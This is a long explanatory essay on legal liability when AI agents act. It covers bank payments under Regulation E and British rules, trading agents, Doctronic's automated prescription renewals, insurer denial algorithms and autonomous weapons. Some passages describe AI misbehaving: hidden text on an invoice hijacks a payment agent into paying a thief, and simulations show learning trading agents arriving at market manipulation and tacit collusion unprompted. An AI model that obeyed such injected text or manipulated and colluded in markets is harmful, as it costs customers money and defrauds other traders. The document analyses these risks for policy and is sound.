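If a thief uses a stolen card or password, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report the theft. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of discovering it pays at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500, but only if the bank can show that an earlier report would have prevented the extra loss. A customer who does not report an unauthorised payment within 60 days of receiving the bank statement that shows it can lose everything the thief takes after those 60 days.

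A customer's carelessness does not raise these limits. Under the official interpretation of the rule, even a customer who writes a PIN on the card keeps the same protection. The bank has to prove that a disputed payment was authorised, and no contract can waive the customer's rights under the Act or impose a higher limit.

However, the rule has an exception for people the customer has given access to. If a customer lends a debit card to a cousin for groceries and the cousin buys a television, the customer pays for the television. The customer remains liable for the cousin's purchases until they tell the bank that the cousin may no longer use the account. CBA, a lobby group for US retail banks, argues that the limits on customers' liability may also not apply when a customer has given an agent access. But the official examples are a family member and a co-worker, as 송 notes, and they do not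 mention software.

### A $5,000 payment in three cases

Suppose a customer gives an agent the password to their bank account and asks it to pay a roofer $5,000. The money goes to someone else, and the customer reports the problem the next day. Regulation E would probably divide the loss like this:

| What went wrong | Customer bears | Bank bears | How clear the law is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the instruction | $5,000 | $0 | Fairly clear |
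| A thief stole the password from the agent's developer | $50 | $4,950 | Fairly clear, but Citi's terms conflict with it |
| Hidden text on a web page hijacked the agent | $50 or $5,000 | $4,950 or $0 | Unsettled |
| The bank ignored a notice to revoke the agent's access | $0 | $5,000 | Clear, except just after the notice |

**The agent misreads the instruction** and pays a different roofer with a similar name. The customer gave the agent access, so the exception applies and the bank owes nothing. The customer can ask the other roofer to return the money or claim against the developer, whose contract may limit what it pays. A signed mandate naming the right payee would have prevented the loss if the bank had checked it.

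It is unclear how the exception applies to an AI agent, because it covers a "person" who received access, and Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. A court could treat the developer as that person, or it could treat the agent as the customer's own tool. The customer would probably bear the loss either way, because the exception would apply in the first case and the customer would have made the payment themselves in the second.

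**Someone hijacks the agent.** If a thief steals the password from the developer's computers and sends the money, the payment is unauthorised because the customer never gave the thief access. A prompt report limits the customer's loss to $50. The customer could owe $500 if they learn on Monday that the password was stolen, the thief takes the money on Thursday and they call the bank on Friday. Under Citi's terms, the customer would owe the full $5,000 in both situations. A court would probably refuse to enforce that, because otherwise a bank could avoid the limits by defining theft as permission.

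It is harder to say who pays if the thief never learns the password. Suppose a false invoice contains hidden text that makes the agent pay the thief. The bank can argue that the agent had access and exceeded its authority, as a relative with access might. The customer can argue that the thief made the payment and used the agent to do it. The official interpretation treats a payment as unauthorised if the thief obtained the password from the customer by fraud. This helps the customer a little, but here the thief deceived the agent and obtained no password.

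**The bank ignores a notice to revoke access.** On Monday the customer tells the bank that the agent may no longer make payments, and on Tuesday the agent sends the $5,000. Monday's notice ended the exception, so the payment was unauthorised. The customer owes nothing, because the $50 liability applies only to losses before the notice.

If a customer calls Wells Fargo to block an agent and the agent makes a payment ten minutes later, the customer and the bank could dispute who bears the loss. Under the May agreement, the bank treats a representative's transactions as authorised until it has had a "reasonable opportunity to act", unless the law provides otherwise. Regulation E does not mention such a delay. The customer should also change the password, in case the bank fails to block the agent.

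### Whether the new terms will hold

No court or regulator seems to have tested these terms against Regulation E, according to 송. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect that to change. Citi's agreement also says the bank has no obligation to investigate whether an agent's actions were valid. That clause may also fail in court, because Regulation E requires a bank to investigate a customer's report of an unauthorised payment, usually within ten business days. If the bank needs longer, it generally has to credit the money to the customer in the meantime.

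In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that officials were increasingly interested in the banks' terms. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who give agents access to their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). The state has limited power because most of these banks have national charters, so state officials generally cannot inspect them. A state attorney general can still sue them under state laws that federal law does not override.

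Asking whether a clause is fair is useful even when no court would enforce it, because a customer who reads that every payment made with a leaked password is "authorized" may never ask for the $4,950 the bank owes them.

It is reasonable for the bank not to pay when an agent misreads an instruction, because the bank never saw the instruction. It is less reasonable when a password is stolen, because the bank can notice an unusual login or a large payment to a new payee, and it has less reason to look for them if customers bear the loss. The developer is often in the best position to prevent a misreading, but neither Regulation E nor the banks' terms require it to pay. The American Banker opinion article *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* suggests that liability could shift to AI platforms. This would give developers a reason to have their agents ask the customer to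 confirm the payee before sending $5,000.

### The same payment in Britain

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, though the customer may have to bear up to £35. Unlike US law, the British rules take serious carelessness into account. If the bank proves that the customer was grossly negligent with a password, the customer can lose the whole sum. Giving a password to an unknown agent might count as gross negligence, although the term means much more than an ordinary lapse. The bank bears any losses that occur after the customer reports the problem, unless the customer acted fraudulently.

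Britain also has a safer way to let outside software make payments. The FCA can authorise a company as a payment initiation provider, and a bank then needs objective security reasons to block it. If a payment made through the provider was unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first and recovers the money from the provider if the provider was at fault. An AI company could offer payments this way, so customers would not have to find out whose system failed. The arrangement would help less if the agent misread an instruction, because the bank could still argue that the customer had consented to the payment.

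Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money by domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. Regulation E gives no comparable protection to Americans who are tricked into making the payment themselves. The British scheme was designed for cases in which a fraudster deceives a person, so it is unclear whether it covers a customer whose agent paid the false invoice.

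### When the agent belongs to the firm

A customer is in a much stronger position when the bank's own agent makes the mistake. If a customer asks for a transfer of $500 and the bank's software sends $5,000, the bank has made an error that Regulation E requires it to correct. Citi accepts liability in its agreement, with some exceptions, for transfers it fails to make on time or in the correct amount. Its terms on outside agents do not apply to AI tools Citi provides.

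A firm that trades with its own money has nobody to refund, but others may still suffer from its losses. Knight Capital's trading failure in 2012 involved an old program that the firm had stopped using in 2003. Knight's new code reused a switch that had once started this program, so the server that the technician had missed ran the old program again. The program should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the part that counted completed trades. It kept buying and selling, and turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

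Knight's shareholders bore most of the $460 million loss. A group of investors rescued the firm with $400 million in return for most of its shares, and a rival took it over the following year. The exchanges cancelled trades in only a few stocks whose prices had moved sharply, so most traders on the other side kept their gains. The Securities and Exchange Commission could fine Knight even though nobody there had meant to send the orders, because the rule Knight broke required adequate controls regardless of intent.

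### Market abuse without intent

The main US laws against market manipulation usually require proof of intent. In spoofing, for example, a trader places large orders that they plan to cancel before anyone accepts them. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their prices, and the spoofer then sells to them. Because honest traders also cancel orders all the time, the offence is placing an order while planning to cancel it.

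In 2015, a jury convicted Michael Coscia in the first US criminal trial for spoofing. Coscia had used a program to place the orders, and the programmer testified about what Coscia had asked for. The program's design showed what Coscia wanted, so the court did not need to look for intent in the software itself.

A learning agent may have no such design. Its developers might tell it only to make money and let it discover by trial and error which orders are profitable. In a 2020 simulation, Takanobu Mizuta let an algorithm search for profitable trading strategies in an artificial market, and it arrived at market manipulation although no one had told it to. If a real trading agent did the same, a prosecutor might find no person who planned the false orders. An agent based on a language model might leave written reasoning describing such a plan, but this would not prove that anyone at the firm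 shared it or knew of it.

Firms still bear some responsibility. A manager who sees an alert about a suspicious trading pattern and leaves the agent running may be reckless, which is enough for some US offences. Regulators can also punish a firm for poor supervision. British and EU regulators can impose civil penalties for trading that is likely to give a misleading impression of supply, demand or price, even if nobody intended it. This standard suits learning agents better than one based on intent, because the regulator can judge the orders themselves. A firm could also be punished for orders that looked suspicious but had a good purpose, so the rules allow a defence for legitimate trading.

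### Algorithms that learn to collude

Collusion is even harder to fit into existing law, because each agent's trades may look normal by themselves. Suppose two funds' agents both know that a share is about to rise. Each can buy a little or a lot in each round of trading, and heavy buying pushes up the price they pay:

| | Agent B buys a little | Agent B buys a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A buys a little** | Each earns $60 | A earns $30, B earns $80 |
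| **Agent A buys a lot** | A earns $80, B earns $30 | Each earns $45 |

In a single round, each agent earns more by buying a lot, whatever the other does, so both end up with $45. If they meet repeatedly, an agent can retaliate against heavy buying by buying heavily too. If both have been buying a little, an agent that switches to buying a lot gains $20 once, but two rounds of retaliation cost it $15 each, or $30 in total. Agents that learn from their profits can therefore settle on buying a little without exchanging messages.

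*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, found this behaviour in simulated markets. The trading algorithms earned more than they would have under competition, without any agreement, communication or intent to collude. The simulations also produced a second kind of collusion, which involved no retaliation. An agent might buy heavily a few times, lose money through bad luck and wrongly conclude that heavy buying is never profitable. If all the agents make the same mistake, they trade cautiously and earn more as a result. In both cases the market becomes less competitive, and prices reflect less of what the agents know.

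US antitrust law generally punishes agreements to restrict competition, not parallel behaviour alone. Two fund managers who agreed to limit their buying could go to prison, but if their AI agents separately learned to do the same, there might be no agreement to prosecute. The other investors would each lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

So far this evidence comes from simulations with simple algorithms and few competitors, while real markets have many more traders and less stable conditions. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that language models setting prices for competing sellers also kept prices high, without the long training that simpler algorithms need. Small changes in the wording of the models' instructions affected how high prices went. There is similar evidence from a real market outside finance. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where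 two German petrol stations competed, profit margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted pricing software.

A firm could check for collusion before launch by running its agent in a simulated market against copies of itself and measuring whether profits stay above the competitive level. Regulators could require the test and penalise a firm that skipped it or ignored the result, much as they penalised Knight for its inadequate controls. But a firm can't test its agent against competitors' secret models, so an exchange or regulator that sees everyone's orders would also have to watch for it once the agents are trading.

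## Who answers when a patient is harmed

A bank can refund a payment that an agent sent to the wrong account, but a patient who loses kidney function can only receive money as compensation. In the United States, the patient usually has to prove that somebody was at fault to get it. Malpractice law is designed for cases in which a clinician made a decision about the patient, but when an agent acts alone, there may be no such clinician.

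### Four possible defendants

| Defendant | Legal standard | What the patient must prove | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | The care a reasonably competent clinician in the same field would give | The clinician owed the patient a duty, fell short of that care and so caused the injury | Expert witnesses may cost more than a small claim is worth |
| Hospital | Liable for its employees' negligence, and must take reasonable care in choosing equipment | An employee was negligent, or the hospital should have known the AI was unsafe | Many doctors are contractors, and the vendor holds the evidence about the AI |
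| Developer | The product must not be defective, and the company must take reasonable care | A defect or careless design caused the injury, and often that a safer design was feasible | Courts may not treat software as a product, and federal approval may block the claim |
| Health insurer | Must pay for the care that the policy covers | The policy covered the care and the insurer wrongly refused it | Federal law often limits what the patient can recover |

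Developers have another defence when a doctor uses their product, which is that they warned the doctor. The maker of a drug or device usually has to warn only the doctor of its dangers, and the doctor decides what to tell the patient. When an agent deals directly with patients, there is no doctor to warn, so its developer will probably find this defence much harder to use.

Even so, Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University, told AJMC, a managed-care journal, that he suspects AI developers will be better placed to "immunize themselves from liability". One way is to cap their liability, which a small clinic may have to accept to get a popular product.

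### When federal approval blocks a claim

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst inside Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery. He sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, and in 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled against him because the catheter had passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Under a doctrine called pre-emption, federal law bars states from adding their own safety requirements to those the FDA sets for such a device, and a jury that found the approved design unsafe would in effect be adding one. A patient can still sue if the company broke the FDA's requirements, for example by selling a version the agency never approved.

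Most medical AI reaches the market by an easier route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that patients can generally still sue over devices cleared this way. The law is less settled for new kinds of device, such as the eye-screening software IDx-DR. The FDA attaches special conditions to these, and a manufacturer could argue that a state court may not require more than those conditions do.

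Doctronic's agent has no FDA authorisation, so the company cannot argue that authorisation blocks a patient's claim. That could change if Congress required federal authorisation before an AI could prescribe. If the FDA then used its strictest route, patients could lose their claim against the developer in cases where no clinician had made the decision. Congress could prevent this by stating in the law that authorisation does not block claims.

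### When a clinician is involved

Suppose a man takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on Doctronic's list. A hospital tells him to stop because his kidneys are failing, but his dispensing record doesn't show this. He later asks for a renewal, takes the drug again and falls seriously ill from too much potassium in his blood.

**The clinician follows wrong advice.** The agent recommends renewal and a physician approves it. A court would ask whether a reasonably careful physician would also have approved it or would have asked for a recent blood test first. The AI's recommendation is not a defence in itself, although the physician's lawyer might argue that careful colleagues rely on the same system.

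**The clinician rejects correct advice.** This time the man mentions his hospital stay, the agent advises against renewing the drug, and the physician renews it anyway. The legal standard is the same, but the agent's log now contains a warning that the physician ignored.

Physicians can therefore face blame whether they follow harmful advice or ignore helpful advice, which Aránguiz Dias and colleagues call a "double bind". The law is more lenient in principle, because a wrong decision is negligent only if a careful physician would not have made it. But in the United States a jury often decides whether a doctor was negligent, and several experiments suggest that AI advice affects jurors' judgments.

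In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. One group read nothing about AI. The others learned that an AI had also missed the problem or had flagged it, and some were also told how often the AI made mistakes. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the result for the brain bleed without AI, and AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, gives the others:

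| What participants read | Found against the radiologist: brain bleed | Found against the radiologist: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% | Not given |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, but half its alarms are false | 48.8% | Not given |

If the groups were equal in size, each had about 130 people. The six-point difference between the first two brain bleed results could then easily be due to chance, but the 23-point rise when the AI flagged the bleed very probably isn't. Telling participants that half the AI's alarms were false removed that entire rise. A Doctronic physician who overrode a correct warning might similarly cite the agent's unnecessary referrals during the pilot.

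The order in which the radiologist and the AI read a scan also affects how people judge the radiologist. In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it (Radiology Business, *Medical malpractice and AI*). In the other, the radiologist read it twice, apparently once before and once after seeing the AI's result. Participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist read the scan twice (AJMC, 2026), although the mistake and the injury were the same in both versions.

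An earlier experiment involved a physician choosing a chemotherapy dose with advice from an AI. Participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the advice, even when it was wrong and harmed the patient, according to *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*.

Together, the experiments suggest that a doctor who fears a lawsuit is safest agreeing with the AI, but this may not be safest for patients. A radiologist who follows up every false alarm sends healthy people for tests, causing anxiety, discomfort and expense, according to Penn State's account of the follow-up study. Real trials could turn out differently because jurors hear expert witnesses and have to reach a verdict together. None of these experiments involved an agent acting without a doctor.

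### When no clinician is involved

In the third version, the agent renews the lisinopril and no physician sees the request. The man has no obvious person to sue for malpractice, because nobody with a medical licence made a decision about him, and software cannot owe him a duty. His original doctor may not know about the renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company updates the dispensing record but leaves patients to tell their own doctors.

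Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises an August article in JAMA Internal Medicine on this problem. When a physician wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can turn to a named, licensed clinician, a licensing board and a malpractice insurer. When the renewal is automated, responsibility is spread among the developer, a contracted physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms.

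The man could still sue the developer for negligence or a defective product, but a court would have to choose a standard. Suppose the agent makes one harmful renewal in 1,000 and physicians make two. If the court judged the agent as a product, it might find no defect, because the agent is safer overall than the doctors it replaces. If the court judged this renewal as it would a physician's, the man could win, because a careful doctor would have asked about his kidneys. The second standard is fairer to him, because a physician with an excellent record still has to answer for a careless decision.

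US courts haven't yet decided who is responsible when an AI agent harms a patient. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello says this is "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

### Doctronic's terms of service

Doctronic has changed its position on its liability during the pilot. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* noted that the company's terms disclaimed liability for the system. In May, the state asked Doctronic to withdraw the malpractice disclaimer. According to Nonalgorithmic, the August article still described terms that denied any physician–patient relationship.

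Doctronic's *Terms of Service* now treat prescription renewals differently from the company's free chatbot. A Doctronic physician is the named prescriber of every renewal, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal". The patient has a physician–patient relationship with that doctor, and each renewal counts as the doctor's practice of medicine. For most claims about the chatbot, the company limits its liability to $200 or the amount the user paid in the past six months, whichever is greater. For renewals, the limit is the amount its insurance covers.

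In principle, this gives the man with kidney failure a doctor to sue. But he would have trouble showing what the doctor did wrong, since the doctor never saw his request. His best argument might be that no careful physician would agree to be the named prescriber for a procedure that renews lisinopril without a recent kidney test. The state's promise not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber protects the doctor's licence, but the doctor could still have to pay damages. Unless the company's insurance covers them, the doctor could end up in Elish's moral crumple zone, answering for thousands of renewals they never read.

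Patients also give up their right to a jury. Under the terms, most disputes go to a private arbitrator, one patient at a time, unless the patient opts out by post within 30 days of registering or first agreeing to the terms. Small claims can still go to court. Evidence may also be hard to get, because the state excused Doctronic from the usual duty to keep patients' medical records and make them available to patients. But the company promised the state that it would log every decision point, and the man's lawyer would need that log to find out whether the agent asked about his kidneys.

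The man may share the blame if he forgot to mention his hospital stay. Suppose his losses are $100,000 and an arbitrator assigns 20% of the fault to him, 30% to the hospital for not cancelling his old prescription, and 50% to Doctronic. In Utah each defendant owes only its own share, so he gets $50,000 from Doctronic and must claim $30,000 from the hospital separately. If he was at least half to blame, he would normally get nothing.

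### The insurance policy nobody has seen

Doctronic says its malpractice policy covers the AI and holds it to the same legal standards as a doctor (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*). Asked about harm to patients, co-founder Adam Oskowitz said, "we will take the risk".

The policy helps patients because a young company might otherwise be unable to pay them. But insurance normally pays only what the company legally owes, and the policy cannot oblige a court to judge the AI as it would a doctor. The terms are also narrower than Oskowitz's promise, because they leave patients to bear any losses above the insurance, unless the law forbids such a limit.

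The state agreement does little to fill this gap. It requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources and makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system. The company must also cover the state's losses if someone sues over the pilot. However, the agreement does not require Doctronic to carry insurance, so the state protected itself better than patients. Utah's definition of regulatory mitigation includes restitution to users, as JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* explains, but Doctronic's agreement has no restitution clause.

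Doctronic does not appear to have published the insurer's name, the policy's limits or its exclusions. Patients therefore can't tell whether the policy covers renewals that no physician reviews, whether it protects the named doctor, or whether legal costs reduce the money available to compensate them.

The limits matter most if one fault harms many people. Suppose the policy pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year, which are common limits for a single US physician. If a bad update caused ten patients $600,000 of harm each, the insurer would pay at most $3 million of the $6 million total. Doctronic's terms cap its "aggregate" liability at the policy's limits, so the company could argue that it owed the patients nothing more.

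No patient is known to have sued. But citing data that the radio station KUER published in October, Nonalgorithmic reports 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If the agent later made a similar mistake when no physician was reviewing its decisions, a patient could use those cases to argue that the company had known of the danger.

### Insurers that deny care by algorithm

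An algorithm can also harm a patient by helping an insurer refuse treatment. In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used the tool's estimates to override doctors and cut off care, and that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time. UnitedHealth says staff use the tool only as a guide and that it does not make coverage decisions.

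In February 2025 a federal court in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law pre-empted them. It let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court could therefore consider whether the company had kept that promise without ruling on whether each patient needed care. The case then moved to the exchange of evidence, and no court appears to have decided yet whether UnitedHealth broke the contracts.

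Another lawsuit accuses the insurer Cigna of using an algorithm to reject claims in bulk and having its doctors sign the denials. The patients cite a report that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In March 2025, a federal court in California let part of the case continue.

Several states now reserve these decisions for clinicians. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, considering the patient's circumstances. Texas banned automated denials that September, and since July 2026 Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to personally review each denial based on medical necessity. California's rule is better than one that only requires a signature, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a case can hardly consider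 the patient's circumstances.

These laws leave out many patients because states generally can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves. Those plans cover more than half of US workers who get insurance through their jobs. Under the federal law for employer plans, a patient who wins a lawsuit can usually recover the cost of the refused care but not compensation for the injury. If an insurer wrongly refuses $12,000 of rehabilitation and the patient falls at home and needs $90,000 of surgery, the insurer may owe only the $12,000 and perhaps legal fees.

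### Patients who are never told

A patient who doesn't know that an agent was involved is unlikely to ask for its log or sue its developer. Utah requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, and how to complain to the state, before the agent discusses a renewal.

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) examines three uses of diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa. One is software in Tanzania that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in places without a radiologist. According to the paper, patients aren't told that AI read their X-ray or how often the software is wrong, and they have no formal way to ask for a human check. If the software misses the disease, the patient may go home untreated and infect others.

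The paper reports a similar lack of notice in Zambia, where AI screens for tuberculosis and diabetic eye disease. In Ghana, some phone users get medical advice from a chatbot without dealing with a clinician, and may not realise that software is assessing them. As of 2024, no African country had formal AI regulation.

The paper relies on published studies and policy documents, not interviews, and it acknowledges that nobody has systematically studied what these patients understand. Some clinics may tell patients more than the documents record. The paper calls for informed consent to the agent's involvement, a right to human review, and explanations that suit each patient's language and education.

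Telling patients that AI will read their X-rays takes little time, since a health worker can read out two sentences beforehand. A right to human review is much harder to provide, because the clinics using the AI have no radiologist. A clinic could send doubtful X-rays, and those of patients who object, to a radiologist in another town. Even then, telling patients about the AI would not compensate those whose tuberculosis it missed.

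### Three ways to fill the gap

The first proposal is to make developers liable for products that act without a clinician. The developer chooses when the agent asks for help and can correct a fault for every patient at once. The American Medical Association favours this approach, and the company behind IDx-DR has long said that it accepts liability for its software's performance and carries malpractice insurance. The EU's new product liability rules already partly adopt this approach.

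Deciding which products act alone is difficult because, as Aránguiz Dias and colleagues point out, people dispute the boundary between assistive and autonomous systems. A vendor could add a doctor who approves every decision in three seconds and call its product assistive. A court would need to ask whether the doctor had enough time and information to reject the agent's decision.

The second proposal is a no-fault fund, which pays injured patients whether or not anyone was to blame. New Zealand has compensated medical injuries this way for decades, and in return patients there mostly give up the right to sue. The US has a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a small tax on each dose. A fund for AI renewals could be expensive by comparison. If one renewal in 10,000 caused $50,000 of harm, the fund would need $5 per renewal, more than the $4 Doctronic charges. If the rate were one in 100,000,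 it would need 50 cents.

A fund would help the man with kidney failure because it could pay him without anyone examining the software, although he would still have to show that the renewal made him ill. But if every developer paid the same levy, a careless one would have little financial reason to improve. The levy would have to rise with the harm each developer's agent caused, and somebody would still have to investigate mistakes.

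The third proposal is to license the AI itself as a practitioner. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reports that some states are considering this, with compulsory audits, for systems that diagnose or prescribe without supervision. A licence would give patients somewhere to complain and let a board stop a dangerous agent. It would not compensate injured patients, so a company would still have to be responsible for the agent.

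Developer liability is the best starting point because it compensates the patient and gives the company that can fix the agent a reason to do so. To make it effective, a licence could require the developer to be liable for each prescription renewal as a physician would be, publish its insurance limits, give patients their records and let them go to court. Utah could write all four conditions into Doctronic's next agreement without waiting for a new kind of licence. A no-fault fund makes more sense later, once there are enough renewals to estimate how often they cause harm.

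## Who answers when a state's autonomous system causes wrongful harm

A patient harmed by Doctronic's agent can at least bring a claim against the company, but if a foreign air force bombs a family's car by mistake, the family may find no court willing to hear their case. In principle there are four routes to accountability: the state can answer to other states, the operator can face trial, the commander can face trial, or the victims can sue the government or its contractor.

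### Four routes and their tests

A state is responsible under international law if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is usually easy because a state answers for everything its armed forces do, even when soldiers disobey orders. Autonomy makes a breach harder to prove. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and require feasible precautions, such as verifying the target, but lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks these rules. If a system fails in a way that no test had revealed, the state can argue that it did everything feasible.

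Criminal liability for a war crime usually requires intent. At the International Criminal Court (ICC), a defendant generally has to mean to cause the result or know that it will follow "in the ordinary course of events". In 2015 a US gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 of its staff but charged nobody with a crime. It concluded the attack was not a war crime because the crew had not known the building was a hospital. An operator who trusts a wrong recommendation has much the same defence, and automation bias makes such honest mistakes more likely. National military law can also punish carelessness, for example as dereliction of duty.

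Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only if there was a crime. Software cannot commit one, and an operator who made an honest mistake may not have committed one either.

The knowledge test causes further difficulty. The ICC's phrase "should have known" can cover a commander who failed to ask obvious questions. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required the commander to have had information that gave some warning, and it ruled in 2001 that neglecting to look for information was not enough. If a contractor's tests show that a targeting program often fails when its data are old, a commander who never asks for the results might meet the ICC's test but not the tribunal's. Even a commander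 who has read the results has learned only that accidents are likely, not that subordinates are about to commit crimes.

Civil claims don't require proof of criminal intent. Victims must first overcome the immunities that protect governments and their suppliers, and then show negligence or a defective product.

### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for some killings by autonomous weapons. He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding and feeding prisoners would take too many resources.

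Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmer could not predict what the system would do after learning from experience, and may have warned the military that the system could choose badly. The commander sent the aircraft on its mission, but the orders did not determine its choice of target. The machine chose the target, but it cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that fighting a war justly requires somebody who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. He compares them to child soldiers, who are not fully under their officers' control but are too young to bear full responsibility.

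Sparrow's argument applies only to highly autonomous machines. He accepts that designers or the commander can answer for what a weapon does if it is predictable enough. A program that matches vehicles to a pattern and ranks them for an officer is much closer to that kind of weapon than to the aircraft in his example.

### Three replies

Some critics reply that commanders accept the risk when they deploy the weapon, so they can fairly answer for a choice their orders did not determine. An artillery officer does not control exactly where each shell lands but is still responsible for firing near a village, much as the driver with epilepsy is responsible for driving. Sparrow anticipated the artillery comparison and thought it weakened as machines became more autonomous. An autonomous weapon may select a different target altogether, whereas a stray shell lands near the one the officer chose. The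 critics' reply is strongest when commanders know how often the weapon errs and under what conditions. If testers withheld this information, blaming the commanders would put them in Elish's moral crumple zone.

Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that developers and the chain of command share responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions because they all set limits on what it can do. His view rejects the assumption that one party must bear all the blame, and it fits cases like the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, in which people at several levels of the company were at fault. However, a dozen people might each deserve only a mild reprimand for an attack that killed a family, and if everyone took reasonable care, nobody is to blame.

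Others argue that a state can be liable even if no individual is guilty. They reject Sparrow's premise that a killing in war is acceptable only if someone can fairly be blamed for it. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should be liable for "war torts", serious violations of the laws of war that may occur without any individual intending them. This would help victims most, because their compensation would not depend on finding a culprit. However, a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of fighting, and compensation does not satisfy people who want someone to answer personally for a death.

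### A van on a list of targets

Suppose a targeting program lists 12 vehicles that it links to an armed group. An operator approves the whole list in one minute, or five seconds per vehicle, and a drone destroys a van with a family of five inside. The program had linked the van to a fighter's phone, but the fighter had sold the phone to the van's driver a month earlier.

| Route | What someone would have to prove | Records needed |
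|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The armed forces carried out the strike without taking feasible precautions | Strike log, age of the phone data, other checks available at the time |
| Operator's criminal liability | The operator knew that the van was probably civilian, or ignored a duty to check it | What the screen showed, time spent on each target, messages, training and rules |
| Command responsibility | The operator committed a crime, and the commander knew or should have known and did not act | Reports of earlier mistakes, test results sent to the commander, orders about speed |
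| Claim against the government | A law allows the lawsuit, and careless staff caused the deaths | All of the above, in a form that a court can use |
| Claim against the contractor | A defect caused the strike, and no special defence applies | Specifications, contractor's tests, warnings to the military, version of the program |

State responsibility looks like the strongest route to accountability. If an analyst could have discovered the sale of the phone in ten minutes, and the van posed no immediate threat, then a human review longer than five seconds was feasible. The operator probably committed no war crime, because they believed that the van carried fighters. They may be guilty of dereliction of duty if the rules required a check of each vehicle, but if the orders allowed only five seconds, most of the fault lies further up the chain of command.

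A prosecutor might do better to charge the commander directly for ordering that pace. If tests showed that 10% of the program's recommendations were civilian vehicles, the chance that all 12 on a list were correct would be 0.9^12, or about 28%. Over 30 lists, the commander should expect about 36 civilian vehicles among 360 targets. The commander would be almost certain that the orders would kill civilians, without knowing which strikes would kill them. The prosecutor could argue that these deaths follow in the ordinary course of events, or that the attacks are indiscriminate. No court appears to have decided such a case.

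The military and its contractor hold every record in the table. If the operator claimed to have studied the van for ten minutes, the family would need the approval times to disprove it.

### Immunity, secrecy and self-investigation

States are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ruled that Italian courts could not hear claims against Germany over Nazi war crimes. A victim's family could sue in the country that carried out a strike, but US law excludes negligence claims against the federal government over wartime combat or harm that occurs abroad. The Pentagon can make condolence payments without admitting fault, but victims have no right to them.

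The 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes* shows that the choice of legal route can determine whether victims' families are compensated. Relatives of the passengers sued the US government and the makers of the ship's combat system, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 1992 because the harm arose from combat. Iran's case at the International Court of Justice ended in a 1996 settlement, under which the United States paid the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. However, a state can bring such a case only if the other state has accepted the court's jurisdiction, and the families depend on their government to pursue it.

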